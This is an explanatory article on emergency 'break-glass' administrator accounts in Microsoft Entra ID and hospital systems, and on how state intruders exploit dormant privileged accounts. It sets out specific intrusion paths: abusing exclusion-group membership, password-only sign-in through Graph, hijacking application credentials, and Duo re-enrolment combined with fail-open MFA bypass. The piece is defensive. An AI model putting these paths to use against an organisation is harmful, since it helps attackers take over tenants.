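# Break-glass accounts: emergency access to cloud systems and AI model weights, and how state intruders exploit it

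## What a break-glass account is and why organisations keep one

A break-glass account, also called an emergency access account, is a highly privileged account that an organisation reserves for times when its normal administrators cannot sign in. The organisation exempts it from some of the rules that guard ordinary administrators' accounts, because those rules may be what locked them out. The same exemptions make the account attractive to intruders, including hacking groups that work for governments. At an AI laboratory, emergency access may also open a path to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

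### How a company signs in to its cloud

Tarn Optics is an imaginary company that makes microscope lenses and employs 300 people. It rents its email, file storage and servers from Microsoft. When an employee opens any of these, a service called Microsoft Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory) checks who is signing in and what that person may do. Tarn's own instance of Entra ID, with its own users and settings, is called its tenant.

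Roles determine what a person may do inside the tenant. Most of Tarn's staff have no administrative role. Ines, who runs IT, and her colleague Tomasz can both act as Global Administrator, the role with the widest control, which lets them create and delete accounts, assign other roles and change the sign-in rules. They are "eligible" for the role, which means that each must activate it before doing administrative work, and Tarn can require somebody else to approve the activation. An "active" assignment needs no such step. Making Ines eligible limits what a thief gains by stealing her password, because on most days her account has no administrative powers.

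Two further controls can stop the thief. Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code on a phone. Conditional Access is the set of rules Entra ID uses to allow a sign-in, block it or ask for more proof. Tarn, for example, might let administrators sign in only from a laptop the company manages. Each rule can have exclusions, which exempt named accounts or groups, and an emergency account is normally exempted this way.

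Somebody at Tarn has to create such an account before an emergency happens. Microsoft's older directory software, which companies run on their own servers, comes with a built-in Administrator account, but an Entra tenant does not, as the security consultant Brandon Colley points out in Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators.

### How administrators lock themselves out

Microsoft lists five situations in which an organisation might need the account, and Tarn could run into any of them.

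Suppose Tarn still keeps its staff directory on a server in its own building and has federated it with Entra ID. Federation means that Entra ID redirects each employee to Tarn's server, the identity provider, which confirms who she is, instead of checking her password itself. If the server fails, neither Ines nor anyone else whose account depends on it can sign in, even though Microsoft's cloud is running normally and Ines remembers her password. An account that exists only in the cloud avoids this problem because its sign-in doesn't go through Tarn's server.

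A mobile network failure can also lock administrators out. If Ines and Tomasz registered only text messages and phone calls as their second proof, they could not complete MFA during the failure, even with correct passwords. They may be stuck even if they are already signed in, because activating the administrator role can require a fresh second proof.

The third case can happen without an outage. Tomasz has left, Ines is the last Global Administrator, and then she leaves too. Entra ID does not let anyone delete the last Global Administrator account from the cloud side, but it does not stop the personnel department from deleting or disabling the account in the company's own directory, as a diligent department does on a leaver's last day. Tarn may then be unable to recover the account.

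Microsoft lists natural disasters separately, though they mainly cause the earlier failures to happen together. A flood could knock out the server room and the mobile mast on the same night, and Ines may be unreachable too. A backup that works when only one of these fails may not work when both do.

The fifth case is the oddest, because nothing has broken. Tarn decides that no one should hold high privilege permanently, so it makes every Global Administrator and every Privileged Role Administrator, the role that manages role assignments, eligible rather than active. It also requires approval for every activation, but nobody fills in the list of approvers. By default, Entra ID then uses whoever currently holds one of those two roles in active form as approvers, and no one does. Ines cannot activate her role until an active administrator approves, and no one can become an active administrator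 until an activation goes through. Each setting is defensible on its own, and ordinary staff can keep working, so Tarn may discover the deadlock only when it next needs to change something.

Conditional Access can create a similar circular dependency. If Ines writes a rule that blocks everyone without a managed laptop, and the system that recognises managed laptops fails, the rule blocks the people who can change it. Colley gives this kind of dependency as the reason for excluding emergency accounts from the rules. According to Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, the consequences of having no working emergency account are the loss of all administrative control over the tenant, followed by an appeal to Microsoft's support staff and extended downtime.

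Other vendors give much the same reasons. AWS's *Implement break-glass procedures*, Amazon's advice to its cloud customers, covers the failure of the identity provider and the absence of key people, and adds security incidents. In the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Break Glass Accounts*, Morey Haber, an adviser at the security vendor BeyondTrust, gives the example of a ransomware attack, which may disable the usual recovery tools or lead the defenders to switch them off to protect them. Tarn could need its break-glass account when it no longer trusts Ines's account.

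### The idea in hospitals

*Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* (Latulipe, Quandt and colleagues, 2018), a study of patients' online records, explains that the name comes from the fire alarm behind a pane of glass. Anyone can break the pane, but not without being noticed. Hospital computing had adopted the phrase by 2004, when a joint committee of the American, European and Japanese manufacturers' associations NEMA, COCIR and JIRA published *Break-Glass*, a white paper on scanners and medical information systems. It addresses a problem close to Tarn's, in which an operator needs the machine when normal authentication fails or cannot be completed.

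A year earlier, in February 2003, the US government had published the Security Rule under HIPAA, the 1996 health insurance and privacy statute. The notice in the Federal Register (2003) gave most of the organisations it covered until April 2005 to comply. eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, the online text of the regulation as it stood in July 2026, still obliges them to have procedures "for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". The regulation labels this duty "required", whereas encryption of stored records has the softer label "addressable". A January 2025 proposal would abolish this distinction, with final action projected for July 2027, according to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*. The emergency duty would stay mandatory whether or not the proposal is adopted.

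HIPAA requires an emergency access procedure but doesn't specify its form, so a hospital can comply without a break-glass account. The same section also requires a unique identifier for each user and a way to record and examine activity. A shared emergency account is hard to reconcile with the unique identifier requirement unless the hospital keeps its own record of who opened the safe.

In some hospitals, "break the glass" came to have a slightly different meaning, in which a clinician, signed in normally under her own name, overrides a refusal to show her a particular record. Researchers in Porto built such a system for the Hospital S. João. Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues observed in *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (2006) that before the system existed, a member of staff could walk into the medical records room and read whatever was there, and would face consequences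 only if someone happened to see and grow suspicious. Their design displayed a warning and froze the system until the user either turned back or chose a reason for continuing. It then notified the user's superior. The researchers also asked what would happen if managers received so many notices that they stopped reading them.

Four years later the group published figures on access to genetic reports. A Portuguese law restricted access to genetic information, and the hospital allowed eleven doctors to open the reports directly; any other doctor had to break the glass. Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, in *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* (2010), counted 385 attempts by other doctors over fifteen weeks in 2009. The doctor went ahead in 208 of them and turned back at the warning in 177. The paper also reports that these doctors' accesses fell to 11% of the genetic reports,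 from 17% in the same weeks a year before. This is weak evidence that the warning worked, because the number of reports had tripled, from 1,093 to 3,274. Seventeen per cent of the smaller number is about 186, so the other doctors opened slightly more reports than before. The 177 times doctors turned back are better evidence, though the researchers caution that some doctors may at first have taken the warning for a software fault and tried several times.

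Norway had many more overrides. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (2021) summarises an access-control study there, which found that staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and that about 45% of all users did so. At that rate, reviewers can learn almost nothing from an override about whether the person had a good reason, and a nurse looking up a neighbour would be one entry among tens of thousands. The Porto researchers' worry about unread notices applies strongly here.

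### An exemption works for whoever holds the key

The cloud account, by contrast, should sit unused for months. This helps the defender only if someone is monitoring the account. If Tarn tests it four times a year, on dates its security staff know, then a fifth sign-in is either an emergency that the whole company has already noticed or a break-in. Without monitoring, the idleness helps the intruder. Ines uses her account every day, so she would notice if someone changed her password or read her mail. Nobody uses the emergency account daily, so a stranger could control it from one drill to the next without being noticed.

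Haber calls these accounts "both a safeguard and a liability", and compares a neglected one to an office back door propped open for a thief. His employer sells software for controlling privileged accounts, so he has a commercial interest in the warning, but the reasoning does not depend on trusting him. Each condition Tarn removes so that the account will survive an outage is one that an intruder no longer has to meet. A thief with Ines's stolen password would still have to pass MFA, use a managed laptop and get approval for the administrator role. The emergency account skips the last two by design.

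Excluding a break-glass account from sign-in conditions need not make it easy to enter, because the user still has to present a credential. Microsoft now expects that credential to be a cryptographic key that a fake login page cannot capture, whereas Colley recalls that early advice exempted these accounts from MFA altogether. With a strong key, most of the risk lies with the people who guard it and the places where it is kept.

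Adding custodians improves availability but weakens secrecy, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that each custodian holds a copy of the key and can use it alone, that each has a 20% chance of being unreachable on the day of an emergency, and that each has a 1% chance per year of losing the key to a thief. With one custodian, Tarn stays locked out in 20% of emergencies and runs a 1% yearly risk of theft. With three, the chance that all are unreachable falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, while the yearly chance that at least one key is stolen rises to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The calculation understates the chance of a lockout with three custodians because it treats them as independent, when one flood can make all three unreachable.

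### What state intruders look for

Criminals often want money quickly, while state intruders, meaning groups that work for a government or that investigators attribute to one, more often want to collect information over a long period. The best account for that purpose is highly privileged, stays valid for years, attracts no attention when used, and still works after the victim has discovered the intrusion and tried to end it.

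The clearest official description of this preference is *SVR cyber actors adapt tactics for initial cloud access*, an advisory that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in February 2024 with agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. It covers the group known as APT29, Midnight Blizzard or Cozy Bear, which the agencies judge to be almost certainly part of the SVR, a Russian intelligence service. According to *Russian Cyber Actors Target Cloud-Hosted Infrastructure* (2024), NSA's announcement of the advisory, the group gets into cloud systems primarily through automated system accounts and inactive accounts.

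Automated and inactive accounts both suit the group's needs. An automated account runs an application and has no person behind it, so MFA is hard to apply, and it often has high privileges because the application needs them. NCSC advises giving such an account only the access its application requires. Inactive accounts, which belonged to people who have left, can let the group back in after it has been expelled. In some incidents, the victim forced every user to reset their password to expel the intruders, who then regained access by signing in to inactive accounts and following the reset instructions. The group also routes its connections through home broadband addresses, which makes a sign-in from abroad look like an employee working from home. NCSC therefore advises defenders to use several kinds of log and not to rely on network addresses alone.

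The advisory mentions no emergency access accounts, so it is evidence about what these intruders seek, not about break-glass accounts themselves. But break-glass accounts closely resemble those targets. Tarn's emergency account permanently holds the highest role, its credential must not expire, and nobody uses it for most of the year. A response team in a hurry might also skip it during a mass reset, because it is the fallback if the reset goes wrong.

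NCSC recommends regular reviews to find and disable inactive accounts, but Tarn can't apply this to its emergency account, which it deliberately keeps idle and enabled. Another NCSC recommendation fits better. Defenders can create "canary" accounts, which look like working service accounts but are never used by a real service, and urgently investigate any activity on them. Any use of a canary is enough to raise the alarm, but when Tarn's emergency account is used, Tarn must first rule out a drill or a real emergency, so someone has to know when the drills are.

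## Microsoft Entra's emergency access account as designed in 2026

Each part of Microsoft's current design guards against one way Tarn could lock itself out, mostly by having the emergency account share as little as possible with the accounts Ines and Tomasz use every day. Microsoft tells customers to create at least two emergency accounts, both with the Global Administrator role. Tarn can use the second if the first is accidentally deleted, its key is lost, or a test of it goes wrong.

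### What each part is for

Both accounts must be cloud-only, so that they keep working when Tarn's own server fails. Their sign-in names end in onmicrosoft.com, the domain that Microsoft gives every tenant. Companies set up federation separately for each domain, so an emergency account under Tarn's own federated domain would depend on that server. Microsoft also wants companies to keep emergency access to the cloud independent of emergency access to their own servers.

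The emergency account's Global Administrator role must be permanently active, because the activation step could be what has failed. The drawback is that anyone who signs in to the account has full control immediately.

Microsoft recommends a passkey that follows the FIDO2 standard as the credential. Tarn might buy a small USB security key and register it for the account. The key then generates a linked pair of numbers, a private one that never leaves the device and a public one that Entra ID stores. At each sign-in, Entra ID sends a new random challenge, the key signs it with the private number, and Entra ID checks the signature against the public one. The key ties each credential to one website's address, so a fake login page at another address gets no usable signature. Ines also has no code to type that a thief could capture. A company that runs its own certificate system can use a certificate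 instead. But a certificate has an end date, and Microsoft requires that the emergency credential never expire, so somebody has to renew the certificate in time.

The emergency credential should also differ from the one other administrators use. In Microsoft's example, administrators sign in with the Microsoft Authenticator phone app and the emergency accounts use security keys, which still work if the app fails. This separation is getting harder. On 1 September 2026, Microsoft began making passkeys the default, enabling them automatically for people who had relied on text messages or voice calls (Microsoft, 2026). Ines may soon sign in every day with a passkey, the same method Microsoft recommends for emergencies. Tarn could let her keep a passkey on her phone and buy physical keys for the emergency accounts, but a fault in the way Entra ID checks passkeys would affect both. Using a certificate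 for one of the two emergency accounts would guard against that.

Emergency accounts that still rely on text or voice codes also face a deadline. Microsoft will stop delivering those codes to Global Administrators on 1 July 2027, five months later than for most users. After that date, an administrator with no other second factor must register a passkey before she can continue, unless her company has arranged its own telephone provider. Having to register during an emergency could delay her access.

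Tarn then exempts the accounts from every Conditional Access policy that blocks or restricts sign-in. Policies in report-only mode need no exclusion, since they only record what they would have done. Microsoft suggests putting the accounts in a dedicated group, such as EmergencyAccess, and excluding that group from each policy. It also suggests writing contingency policies in advance, which administrators can switch on during an outage to restore access for the most important users.

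Staff should use the accounts only from a designated secure workstation, a computer that the company keeps for sensitive administrative work. A passkey stops a thief from signing in, but malicious software already on the computer could still act through Ines's session. Tarn would normally use Conditional Access to block sign-ins from any other device. The emergency accounts are exempt from such rules, so Tarn has to rely on its staff to follow the procedure. The workstation must also survive the emergency, and a single one next to the server room might not.

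Microsoft asks companies to validate the accounts at least every 90 days, and whenever IT staff leave or change jobs or the company's Microsoft subscriptions change. KBY Technologies' *Entra ID Break-Glass Accounts* (2026), a commercial guide for administrators, describes a drill for two people, one to sign in and one to record what happens. They check that the key works from the secure workstation, that no policy blocks it, that the account can still carry out an administrative task, and that the alert reaches the right people. Failing to find the key within a target time also counts as a fault. Microsoft's own checklist includes reviewing who may use the accounts, changing the safe combinations after somebody leaves, and confirming that any device needed for sign-in can reach the internet by two routes that won't fail together.

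### The long password in the safe

Two years earlier, the usual arrangement was much simpler. Microsoft's June 2024 guidance described how companies usually split an emergency password into two or three parts, wrote them on separate pieces of paper and locked them in fireproof safes in different places. The password should be random, at least 16 characters long and set never to expire. At least one account had to be excluded from all Conditional Access policies. Microsoft already preferred strong authentication, such as security keys, but it accepted passwords. TechTarget's *How to use a Microsoft Entra ID emergency access account* presents an account without MFA as the way to get in when the MFA system fails.

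That arrangement had clear advantages. Paper needs no battery, network or supplier, and guessing the password was not a serious worry. Sixteen random characters drawn from 94 printable ones allow 94¹⁶ combinations, or about 3.7 × 10³¹, and a thief trying a trillion every second would need more than a trillion years to try them all.

A long password does not help, however, if somebody captures all of it. Hurrying during an outage, Ines could type it into a fake login page or a computer that records keystrokes. Anyone who opens the safes can also photograph the papers and put them back. Tarn would see nothing missing, whereas it could notice that a physical key had gone. If the account requires no second proof of identity, the thief can then sign in with the password alone.

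### Mandatory MFA, stage by stage

In 2024 Microsoft began to require MFA for sign-ins to the tools that administer its cloud, regardless of a customer's own rules. It introduced the requirement in two phases, and the first had two starting dates.

| Enforcement began | Where it applies | What needs MFA | Last of the delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (Phase 1) | Azure portal, Entra admin center, Intune admin center | Any operation, including reading | Postponement until 30 September 2025 |
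| February 2025 (Phase 1) | Microsoft 365 admin center | Signing in | Full enforcement on 9 February 2026 |
| October 2025 (Phase 2) | Azure's command-line tools, mobile app, deployment tools and programming interface | Creating, changing or deleting resources | Postponement until 1 July 2026 |

Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Intune manages a company's laptops and phones. All the dates in the table have now passed. Neowin's *Phase 2 of Azure mandatory MFA begins in October, Microsoft says* (2025) reports Microsoft's statement that MFA enforcement at the Azure portals had reached all Azure tenants by March 2025, although customers with complicated systems could ask for more time. Techzine's *Microsoft requires MFA for Microsoft 365 admin center* (2026) gives the date for that admin center and describes the year before it as a soft rollout. After Phase 2 starts for a tenant,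 Microsoft's support staff can still lift it temporarily, but only a Global Administrator can ask them to, which won't help a company whose Global Administrators cannot sign in.

Microsoft requires MFA for break-glass accounts, even if a customer's own policies exclude them. In April 2026, schiachris (2026), an administrator on Microsoft's forum, described an example in *MFA required for Global Admin without Conditional Access or PIM enforcement*. He had excluded a break-glass account from every Conditional Access policy and ruled out every other setting he could find that might require a second factor, but the Entra and Azure portals still required one. The sign-in log showed that no Conditional Access policy had applied and listed the reason as "App requires multifactor authentication".

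Microsoft has not updated all its advice to match its MFA requirement. As late as April 2026, its workshop guide to planning emergency accounts still recommended random passwords and exempting at least one account from all MFA requirements. If Tarn followed that advice, Ines could open the safe and type the password correctly, but she would need a second proof that nobody had set up before she could work in the portals. Microsoft tells customers that such users shouldn't be locked out but may see a prompt to enable MFA. A thief with the password could answer that prompt as easily as Ines could. Tarn should therefore register the keys when it creates the accounts and check at each drill that they are still there.

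### What the requirement leaves out

Microsoft's MFA requirement does not cover everything an emergency account can do. Phase 2 covers requests to the service that manages Azure resources, and Microsoft says that Microsoft Graph is generally outside it. Graph is the programming interface through which software reads and changes a tenant's users, groups, roles and Conditional Access policies, so a Global Administrator can use it to do much of what is possible in the Entra admin center. Microsoft also says that the requirement for the Microsoft 365 admin center does not affect Graph "at this time", and that general Microsoft 365 services do not require MFA.

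Neither phase of the MFA requirement covers service principals, the Entra ID identities that applications use to sign in. Microsoft advises companies to move automated work to them from ordinary user accounts, which the requirement does cover. Reading information through the Phase 2 tools needs no MFA. Microsoft does not enforce the requirement in Azure for US Government or its other sovereign clouds, the separate versions of Azure it runs for particular governments and countries. For Gallatin, its cloud in China, Microsoft's *Enable multifactor authentication for your Azure tenant by October 1, 2025* (2025) advises customers to adopt MFA but announces no enforcement.

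These limits matter a great deal for an emergency account that still accepts a password alone. Suppose Tarn registered security keys for the account in 2026 but left the 2019 password active and the paper it was written on in the safe. Registering a passkey does not remove the password. A thief who has photographed the paper would fail at the Entra admin center, where Microsoft requires MFA. Microsoft's requirement would not stop him from signing in through Graph. Tarn's own MFA policy would have, but Tarn excluded the account from it.

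Tarn can close most of the gap in an afternoon. It registers at least two keys for each account, stores them in different places, and tests them. Then it replaces the old password with a long random one and destroys the paper that held the old one. Nobody writes the new password down, so there is no copy to photograph. A stricter remedy is a separate Conditional Access policy that requires these accounts to use a phishing-resistant credential for every application. Once that policy is in place, Tarn should also try to sign in with only the password during a drill, outside the administration portals, and treat success as a fault.

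### Who can inherit the exemption

Discarding the password protects the account only as long as no intruder can set a new one. In Entra ID, only other Global Administrators and Privileged Authentication Administrators can reset a Global Administrator's password or change the keys registered to the account. An intruder who controls a Privileged Authentication Administrator's account could add his own credential to the emergency account and gain both its role and its exemption. An intruder who is already a Global Administrator gains less, because he controls the tenant anyway, but he would have a second way in.

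Tarn should therefore give those two roles to very few people and require someone else's approval each time they activate them. It should keep a record of the keys registered for each emergency account, with their serial numbers, and compare it with the list in Entra ID at every drill. Microsoft wants high-priority alerts on any password or role change to these accounts, as well as on sign-ins. Tarn should also review its applications, since an application can have permission to change users' authentication methods.

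Self-service password reset is another possible route, because it lets a user who has forgotten a password prove their identity by other means. Until recently, Entra ID could in some cases accept a phone number or email address that merely appeared in the directory. Microsoft planned to accept only methods the user had already registered from 7 September 2026, according to Techzine's *Microsoft is tightening password reset security in Entra ID* (2026). The change removes the danger from an old phone number that nobody had checked for years. It doesn't help if a former employee registered a personal phone for the account, which is why Microsoft's drill includes a search for personal devices.

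The exclusion group is easier to overlook. Microsoft recommends the group, but its guidance on emergency accounts does not discuss who should be able to edit it. By default, the owners of an ordinary security group can add members, and so can holders of fairly common roles such as User Administrator and Groups Administrator. An intruder who has taken over the account of a User Administrator at Tarn, and who also has a salesperson's stolen password, can add the salesperson to EmergencyAccess. She does not become a Global Administrator, but the rules that required a managed laptop and a second proof of identity stop applying to her, so her password alone may open her mail. An administrator glancing at the policies would see no change, because each of them still excludes the same single group.

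Entra ID has a setting, available only when a group is created, that makes the group eligible to hold administrative roles. The setting also allows only Global Administrators, Privileged Role Administrators and the group's owners to change the membership, so Tarn can use it even if it never assigns the group a role. Tarn should leave the group without owners. If its existing group lacks the setting, Tarn has to create a new group, exclude it from every policy, test the accounts and then delete the old group. Alternatively, Tarn can put an ordinary security group in a restricted management administrative unit, a container whose contents only specifically appointed administrators can change. With either method, the group should contain two accounts, so an alert on any membership change should produce very few false alarms.

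Even if the group is protected, a Conditional Access Administrator can still edit the policies and exclude any account directly. Entra ID's "protected actions" let Tarn require stronger proof, such as a fresh sign-in with a security key, when somebody tries to change a policy. Microsoft (2026) has introduced policy plans, announced on 29 October, which let administrators define users, applications and conditions once for all the rules in a plan. Ines would then be less likely to forget the exclusion when she adds a rule, but a mistaken or malicious edit to the shared definition could change every rule in the plan.

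An intruder may also choose to destroy the emergency accounts to keep the defenders out. Entra ID generally keeps a deleted user account for 30 days so that an administrator can restore it, but an intruder with enough privilege can delete it permanently before then. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra adds a seven-day safeguard against irreversible identity deletion* (2026) describes a preview feature that blocks permanent deletion for the first seven days. It covers cloud-only users and groups, so Tarn can apply it to both emergency accounts and to the exclusion group, and nobody can switch it off afterwards. The initial, reversible deletion still disables the account at once, and somebody with working administrative access has to restore it. If the intruder deletes both emergency accounts and also shuts out Ines and Tomasz, the feature preserves the accounts but gives Tarn no way to reach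 them.

### Full exclusion or one strict policy

Some administrators prefer to exclude the accounts only from the general policies and apply to them the single strict policy described earlier, which requires a phishing-resistant credential for every application.

Excluding the emergency account from every Conditional Access policy works best when the emergency is a mistake in those policies. If an administrator breaks several policies while rewriting them, the excluded account can still sign in and repair them. A strict policy for the emergency account is one more thing the administrator could break, for instance by allowing only a make of security key that differs from the ones in the safe. Microsoft warns that even a policy requiring MFA might make the account unusable in an emergency.

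On the other side, the strict policy requires only the key that Ines already needs at the portals, where Microsoft's requirement applies whatever Tarn excludes. It therefore adds little that could fail, and it blocks password-only sign-in through Graph and everywhere else. This argument has become stronger since 2024, because the mandate means a fully excluded account can no longer get its holder into the portals without a second factor, which was a real advantage during an MFA outage.

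With two accounts, Tarn could apply the strict policy to one and exclude the other from every policy, giving the excluded account a random password that nobody records. In 2024 Microsoft asked for at least one fully excluded account, which allowed this split, but it now recommends excluding all of them. For a company as small as Tarn, the split seems the better choice because a faulty policy would disable only one account, and the other would have no written password to steal.

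### Shared or named accounts

Microsoft mainly recommends emergency accounts that are not assigned to any individual. The keys stay in a secure place that several administrators can reach, and the accounts do not rely on any employee's own phone. Microsoft now also offers individual emergency accounts for administrators as an alternative, which its 2024 guidance did not.

Sharing an account makes it more likely that someone can sign in during an emergency. Assume again the invented 20% chance that any one person is unreachable, and that absences are unrelated. If five people can open the safe, all five are unreachable in 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of emergencies. Two named accounts, one each for Ines and Tomasz, would leave Tarn locked out in 4%. Tarn could match the safe's availability by giving all five people their own accounts, but it would then have five permanently active Global Administrators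 to watch and five keys kept in separate homes.

The figure for the safe holds only if somebody can get to it. After a flood, an administrator with her own key at home can start work while her colleagues are still looking for a way into the building. Microsoft gives remote use as one reason for individual accounts and accountability as the other. The sign-in log shows whose credential was used if the account is named, but with a shared account Tarn has to work that out from its own record of who opened the safe. Individual accounts also make departures simpler, because Tarn can disable one person's account and leave the rest alone.

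Shared accounts suit a company with one main site and few administrators, if it keeps the second key somewhere else. Named accounts make more sense for an organisation with administrators in several countries, or one that must be able to show a regulator who did what.

### An application as a second way in

AdminDroid, which sells administration software for Microsoft 365, recommends a backup to the two emergency accounts. The organisation registers an application in Entra ID, gives it permission to change users, roles, authentication methods and Conditional Access policies, and stores the application's sign-in certificate. If a faulty policy blocks the emergency accounts, a script can sign in as the application and fix the policy.

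The application is appealing because it fails for different reasons than a user account does. Policies aimed at users do not normally affect a service principal, and neither does mandatory MFA. It needs no phone, browser or portal. AdminDroid concedes that Conditional Access policies restricting service principals by location or risk would still block it.

The danger is that less privileged administrators can take over the application. AdminDroid warns that anyone with the Application Administrator or Cloud Application Administrator role can add a new credential to an existing application, sign in as that application and gain the power of a Global Administrator. Companies may give these roles to people who only connect new software, without realizing that those people could take over the tenant. The application's certificate is also weaker than a security key, because somebody can copy its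 private key if Tarn keeps it as a file. The application also combines high privilege with a sign-in that has no second proof, which the NCSC warned about in automated accounts.

AdminDroid advises giving the application a name that does not suggest high privilege. This may delay an intruder slightly, but anyone who can list the applications' permissions will find it. It is safer to restrict both application roles as tightly as Global Administrator, keep the private key in hardware that will not export it, and alert on any new credential. Service principal sign-ins are listed separately in the sign-in logs, so an alert that Tarn wrote for its two emergency users may not cover them.

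The value of the extra route depends on what Tarn expects to go wrong. A quarterly sign-in test should catch most of the failures AdminDroid lists, such as an incomplete exclusion or a badly configured second proof. The application is more useful if both accounts are deleted, which no test can prevent. A large organisation that already monitors its applications closely may find the application worthwhile. Tarn, with two people in IT, would probably add a third Global Administrator that nobody monitors.

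### The Australian government's configuration

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, publishes the Blueprint for Secure Cloud, a model configuration for organisations that use Microsoft's cloud. ASD's *Break glass account setup* specifies two accounts, Break Glass 1 and Break Glass 2. Both are enabled, hold the Global Administrator role, and belong to the groups that the organisation excludes from Conditional Access.

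ASD's settings match Microsoft's on the number of accounts, the role and the exclusion. The ASD page does not specify how the accounts sign in, whether the role is permanently active, where the credentials are kept, which computer staff should use or how often to test. It links to separate guidance on MFA and on hardening authentication, and describes its settings as a baseline that organisations should adapt. An administrator who copied only the two tables could create two Global Administrator accounts that have passwords but no security keys and are excluded from the policies that would have required more than a password.

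ASD refers to more than one exclusion group, where Microsoft suggests one. Several groups let an organisation exempt an account from some policies and keep it under others, but each group is another membership list to protect. The account names, Break Glass 1 and Break Glass 2, also reveal what the accounts are for. By default, any employee can list the users in a company's tenant, so an intruder who takes over a junior employee's account can find both in a few seconds. Less descriptive names would be an easy change, though in most tenants the intruder could also look up who holds the Global Administrator role.

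## Intruders who registered their own second factor on unused accounts, 2021–2025

No incident report published by late 2026 appears to describe a state intruder signing in with an account that the victim had formally set aside for emergencies. When break-glass accounts come up in these reports, they are usually part of the repair. For instance, Microsoft's incident responders note that Entra ID automatically exempts administrators from any Conditional Access policy they write, and advise companies to remove that exemption and give it to a break-glass account. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025), a paper on access to sensitive data, likens the account in a breach at Microsoft to break-glass access because the account had high privileges, but this is not evidence that Microsoft kept it for emergencies.

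The lack of cases may mean that companies guard these accounts well, or that intruders seldom need them, since an intruder who controls one administrator account can create more. Preliminary analysis of the 2026 attack on the medical technology company Stryker, by a group with suspected links to Iran, indicated that the attackers took over administrators' accounts and created new Global Administrators, according to ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems, Mass Device Data Wiped Without*.

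Other intruders get in without user accounts. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* covers an October 2026 campaign by a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group made more than 151,000 failed attempts to guess the passwords of 327 accounts. It signed in to customers' tenants as applications, using credentials that belonged to ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software. In one tenant, an application assigned itself the top administrator role.

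A third possibility is that some of the accounts in the published cases were break-glass accounts and nobody outside the victim organisations knows. Most victims are anonymous, and investigators seldom explain why an account existed. Intruders would easily recognise a break-glass account. Oort's *Break-Glass Account Successful Sign In* describes a monitoring product that automatically identifies emergency accounts from common naming patterns.

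The best available evidence therefore comes from accounts that resemble break-glass accounts, above all in that they stay enabled, have no everyday user and lack a working second factor. No case below matches in every respect, and each involves a single victim, so the cases show how such an intrusion works but not how common it is.

### A half-deleted account at an NGO

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published the most detailed official account of a state intrusion of this kind, *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access by Exploiting Default Multifactor Authentication* (2022), as advisory AA22-074A. It describes a breach of an unnamed non-governmental organisation by Russian state-sponsored intruders, who gained access as early as May 2021.

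The NGO kept its accounts and passwords in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory software for a company's own servers, and used Duo, a service owned by Cisco, to check the second factor. One account had been idle so long that it no longer had a device enrolled in Duo, but it was still enabled in Active Directory. The intruders repeatedly guessed at its simple, predictable password until they found it. Duo's default settings allowed a dormant account to enrol a new device, so the intruders enrolled one of their own, used it to complete MFA and entered the network.

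Taking the account out of Duo removed the one obstacle that the intruders could not overcome by guessing passwords. They would have needed the owner's old phone if the NGO had left it enrolled, and the password would have been useless if the NGO had also disabled the account in Active Directory. CISA and the FBI tell organisations to disable inactive accounts in every system at once and to check whether their MFA settings allow re-enrolment. They also recommend locking accounts after repeated failed sign-ins to slow down guessing.

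The account did not have administrator rights, so the intruders gained them by exploiting PrintNightmare, a flaw in the Windows printing service. Installing updates promptly protects against this flaw. With an emergency account, the intruders would not have needed this step in the cloud, because such an account already holds the highest role there.

### Fail open, an emergency exemption built into software

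Most of the NGO's staff still had a phone or other device enrolled in Duo, so their passwords alone should not have been enough to log in. The intruders used their new administrator rights to alter a file on a domain controller, one of the servers that run Active Directory, so that its requests for an MFA check never reached Duo. By default, Duo's Windows software was set to "fail open", meaning it let users in without a second factor when it could not reach Duo's server.

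MFA then stopped working for active accounts across the NGO's Windows network. The intruders signed in as ordinary users through the virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection staff use from outside, and then connected to the domain controllers. There they collected credentials for more accounts and repeated the change to get past MFA on those. They then reached the NGO's cloud storage and email and took documents.

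Fail open, like a break-glass account, reflects a decision made in advance that locking people out during an MFA outage would be worse than letting them in on weaker evidence. Microsoft's design permanently exempts two accounts, and a person has to decide there is an emergency and fetch a key to use them. Fail open automatically exempts everyone the software protects whenever a request goes unanswered. The software cannot distinguish between a fault at Duo, a broken cable and a request redirected by an intruder.

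An intruder can therefore cause the emergency himself. If Tarn used fail-open software on its servers, its 300 employees would normally sign in with MFA, but an intruder who controlled the right server could let all of them sign in with only a password whenever he chose. Nobody would need to open a safe, and staff would notice only that signing in was slightly quicker.

The opposite setting, fail closed, refuses every sign-in until the MFA service returns. This is safer against an intruder but worse in an ordinary outage. A company that chooses it needs another way in, which is the reason to keep a break-glass account. For Tarn, letting two people repair a fault would not justify exposing 300 accounts.

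A hospital might reasonably let the computers on its wards fail open, because a delay there can hurt a patient, and still set its domain controllers to fail closed.

CISA and the FBI note that any MFA product can fail open, and they tell organisations to enforce MFA for all users, "without exception". Taken literally, this advice rules out the password-only emergency account, which Microsoft still accepted two years later. Microsoft's mandatory MFA has since brought official emergency-account designs closer to the agencies' position.

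Some settings fall between the two extremes. In its advice on planning for disruptions, Microsoft gives an example in which selected staff may open selected applications if they either use a trusted device or provide strong authentication such as MFA. When the MFA service fails, they still need a trusted device, so a password alone is never enough. The example exempts the emergency accounts and a group of core administrators, so if Tarn copied it, Ines and Tomasz would need a policy of their own.

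### An account that nobody had ever used

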